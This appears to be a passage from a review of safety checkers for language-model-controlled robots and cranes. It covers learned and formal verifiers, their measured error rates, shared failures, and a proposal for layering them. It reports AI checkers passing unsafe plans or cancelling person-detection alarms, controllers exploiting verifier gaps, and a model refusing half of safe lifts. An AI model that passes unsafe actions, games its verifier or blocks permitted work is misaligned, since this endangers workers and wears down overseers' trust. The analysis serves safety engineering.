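Wu and colleagues tested three versions of the Inspector on 390 plans from 30 new scenes. Its pass-or-fail verdicts were correct for 90.0% to 97.7% of the plans, depending on the underlying model. When the Inspector rightly failed a plan, its correction fully matched the expected one in only 35.3% to 67.1% of cases. Even the best version gave nine wrong verdicts, and because the accuracy figure does not separate false passes from false refusals, anywhere from zero to nine of those could have been unsafe plans that it passed.

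The first step is much weaker. From a list of 93 rules, the small model found 37% of those that applied, and it chose exactly the right set for four of 150 tasks. The Inspector therefore has to supply most of the safety knowledge. When the whole system worked through 50 scenes, learning as it went, people confirmed that the final plan was both safe and complete in 16. The other 34 include plans that the Inspector never approved, but Wu and colleagues do not report how many.

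GPT-5.5 writes the plans and also approves the Inspector's corrections, on which the Inspector then retrains itself. Over time the Inspector could come to accept whatever GPT-5.5 accepts. It would also no longer be the program that engineers tested, and the EU's Machinery Regulation requires independent assessment of safety functions that keep learning after sale. Wu and colleagues say that their system does not replace collision avoidance, motion-level safety control or formal verification.

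### A language model that can cancel an alarm

In *Large language model and reinforcement learning based autonomous construction and progress updates*, Xiao, Lin and Yang (2026) describe using a language model in October to help decide whether a real crane kept working. The automated mobile crane lifted 2,400-kilogram concrete blocks from a truck bed onto a retaining wall, taking about four minutes per lift. One learned program planned the route. Another marked the people, blocks and obstacles in the camera image and raised a warning if it found a person anywhere in the image.

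ChatGPT 5 then judged from the same picture whether the person was close enough to be at risk. If so, the control system suspended the lift until the person had left. If not, ChatGPT 5 cancelled the warning. This system examines the scene rather than the crane's next proposed action, and the crane may already be moving when it intervenes, so it is not strictly a checker.

The crane placed its block correctly in about 29 of 35 runs and missed by 1 to 3 centimetres in the rest. These figures measure placement, not safety. During at least one lift, the crane stopped when people entered the work area and resumed after they left. Xiao and colleagues do not report how many times people came near, how many of those times the system missed them, or how many warnings ChatGPT 5 wrongly cancelled. Professional operators watched throughout and could take over.

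The crane's stopping delay and the language model's role would both worry an assessor. The crane stopped two to three seconds after a person appeared. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 3 to 4 metres in that time, enough to get from outside Hong Kong's 3-metre zone to beneath the load. The language model is described as cancelling warnings, which reduces false refusals but can't catch a person the first program missed. Every warning it wrongly cancels is a false pass.

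Reversing the order would fix most of this. The crane could begin its fallback as soon as the first program finds anyone, and the language model could then take its three seconds to advise whether work may resume. The model's slowness would then delay work but not the fallback.

### What each kind of verifier can guarantee

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, September 2026) surveys about 150 such programs and sorts them by who or what supplies the judgement. It uses "verifier" for anything that scores a robot's behaviour, including tools for training robots as well as checkers.

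| Source of the judgement | What it can establish | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Whether the behaviour is what people wanted | Too slow and costly for every command, and people disagree |
| Fixed rules or a proof | That a limit holds for every case the proof covers | Holds only if the rule, the measurements and the model of the machine match reality |
| A separate learned model | A quick verdict on almost any task, with an error rate measured on test cases | The error rate may not hold for different cases |
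| The controller's own signals, such as its uncertainty | An almost free early warning | Measures whether the controller finds the situation familiar, so a familiar-looking failure scores well |

Going down the table, verdicts get cheaper and quicker while the evidence behind them gets weaker, which is where the survey's title comes from.

A learned model can have a statistical guarantee. In conformal prediction, engineers run the model on cases whose outcomes they know, record its errors, and set a margin large enough to cover, say, 95% of them. If a detector misjudges the distance between a worker and the load by less than 0.9 metres in 95% of trial lifts, the checker adds 0.9 metres to its limit. The 95% then holds for later lifts, however the detector works, provided they are drawn from the same pool as the trials. The guarantee does not carry over to a new site in winter, where the lifts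 come from a different pool. It also does not carry over to the same site after the controller has been retrained against the detector, because the training steers the controller towards whatever the detector gets wrong.

This is why Wan and colleagues set a higher standard for a verifier that decides whether a robot may move than for one that sorts training data. Occasional errors average out over a large dataset, but a controller that searches for an acceptable action may find a kind of unsafe action that the verifier always passes, and use it repeatedly. An average accuracy of 97.7% doesn't show whether the verifier has such a gap.

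They therefore recommend reporting the two kinds of error separately and searching for inputs that the verifier wrongly accepts. They say nobody in robotics has yet run such a search against a learned verifier. Of the three systems above, only SafeGate has separate counts of unsafe commands passed and safe commands blocked.

Having a model write the rules does not solve the problem. In two systems the survey covers, a model writes the code that constrains or monitors a robot. The developers of one system test that the generated code runs, but neither system tests whether the code matches what the task requires. SafeGate is better in this respect, because people write its templates and the model only selects among them.

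### Sharing the controller's mistakes

The main objection to a learned checker is that it may fail on the same occasions as the controller. In Wu and colleagues' design, the planner and the Inspector work from the same photograph, so glare that hides a worker's legs hides them from both. If half of the controller's misses come from glare that also causes the checker to miss, the checker can catch at most the other half.

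Using one model as both planner and checker adds a second link between them, because they share whatever their training left out. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of models that predict the results of actions, warn that shared data and internal representations create common-mode failures, and that an evaluator's verdict is useful only if the evaluator is independent enough of what it judges. SAFER, a system described in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), partly addresses this by running a second language model that looks for hazards without relying on the planner's context. This keeps the second model from simply following the planner's reasoning, but doesn't give it different training or a different camera. Even programs written separately by different AI models have tended to fail together.

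A different kind of sensor helps more. A radio tag on a worker's helmet still works in glare, though it doesn't protect a visitor who isn't wearing one. A signaller on the ground sees the load from a different angle than the crane's camera and can shout a warning. Chen and colleagues say that their lifting monitor would let sites use fewer signallers or none. Removing the signaller would save a wage but also remove the check least likely to fail when the camera does.

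### What a formal checker cannot express

Defenders of learned checkers reply that formal checkers miss dangers too. Obi and colleagues write that checking against constraints finds what an engineer thought of and is "structurally blind to everything else". Tests of RoboGuard support this argument. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) explains that RoboGuard writes its safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "never enter this area" or "do this before that". In its developers' tests, which included deliberate attempts to trick the robot, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from over 90% to under 2.5%. In Obi and colleagues' test, it authorised 39% of the unsafe commands, most likely because that test contained more dangers that no existing rule described, such as missing information about who would receive an object.

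A formal checker can also have the right rule and still miss the danger if its input leaves out the relevant details. *GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot with a rule never to enter a construction area. Its planner proposes "go to the hall", and the checker accepts the plan because the hall is allowed, although the shortest way there runs through the construction area. The checker accepted the plan in all 12 test cases built around this gap. When Das and colleagues expanded each command into the full list of places along the route, the same checker with the same rule rejected all 12, and it still gave the right answer on 16 comparison cases.

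For a crane, the equivalent is a proposal such as "take the beam to bay 4", which leaves out the fact that the route passes over the site canteen. The checker needs either the route or every route the crane might take. In one of Das and colleagues' cases, the chosen route was safe but another of equal length was not, so an approval was useful only if the robot could not switch to the other one.

They also connected RoboGuard to a working planner for 14 further cases. Two unsafe plans passed, and five cases produced no verdict, because the planner and the checker used different formats for the command "inspect". All of these tests ran on fixed maps with no robot moving. Das and colleagues state that the guarantee fails if the map is out of date or lacks a passage.

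Both sides are right about the other's weakness, but a formal checker's weakness is easier to manage. An engineer can read its rules and see that the canteen is missing. When a learned model fails to account for the canteen, there is no such sign, and the model may account for it on the next attempt.

### Layering the two

The two kinds of checker can work together if each has only as much authority as its evidence supports. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) separates safety measures that act on the plan, on the choice of each action and on the movement itself, and warns that improving one does not make the whole system safe. It also distinguishes formal guarantees, statistical evidence and plain test results, so that a good test score is not mistaken for a proof.

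For the crane, a language model could read the instruction and the plan before the lift begins, when a minute's delay matters little. It would list hazards and missing facts, and a person would decide how to handle any hazard that has no template. The formal checker would then test every permitted route against the load chart, the clearances and the strength of the frame. Once the beam is in the air, the fast numerical checks would take over, and the fallback would start as soon as a detector found someone in the zone.

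The learned model should be allowed to add refusals but never to cancel one made by the formal checker. Its mistakes then cannot let through an unsafe action that the formal checker alone would have stopped. However, the combined system will refuse more safe actions. If a model like Claude Opus 5.5 held back on 49% of safe lifts, as it did with Cui and colleagues' single pictures, a crane making 100 safe lifts a day would put about 49 needless questions to the crew. Routine lifts should raise fewer, but a crew that gets dozens of needless questions a day will soon answer yes without looking.

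This rule does not protect the worker under the load, because no formal checker would catch a person the detector misses. The site can instead put up a fence with a switch on its gate, so that an interlock checks whether the gate is shut and no model has to recognise a person in a picture. The fence works for most of the beam's journey, but not for the last metre, when two workers have to be beside the columns to bolt the ends. For that part, each worker could hold down a button, and the crane would creep only while both buttons are pressed.
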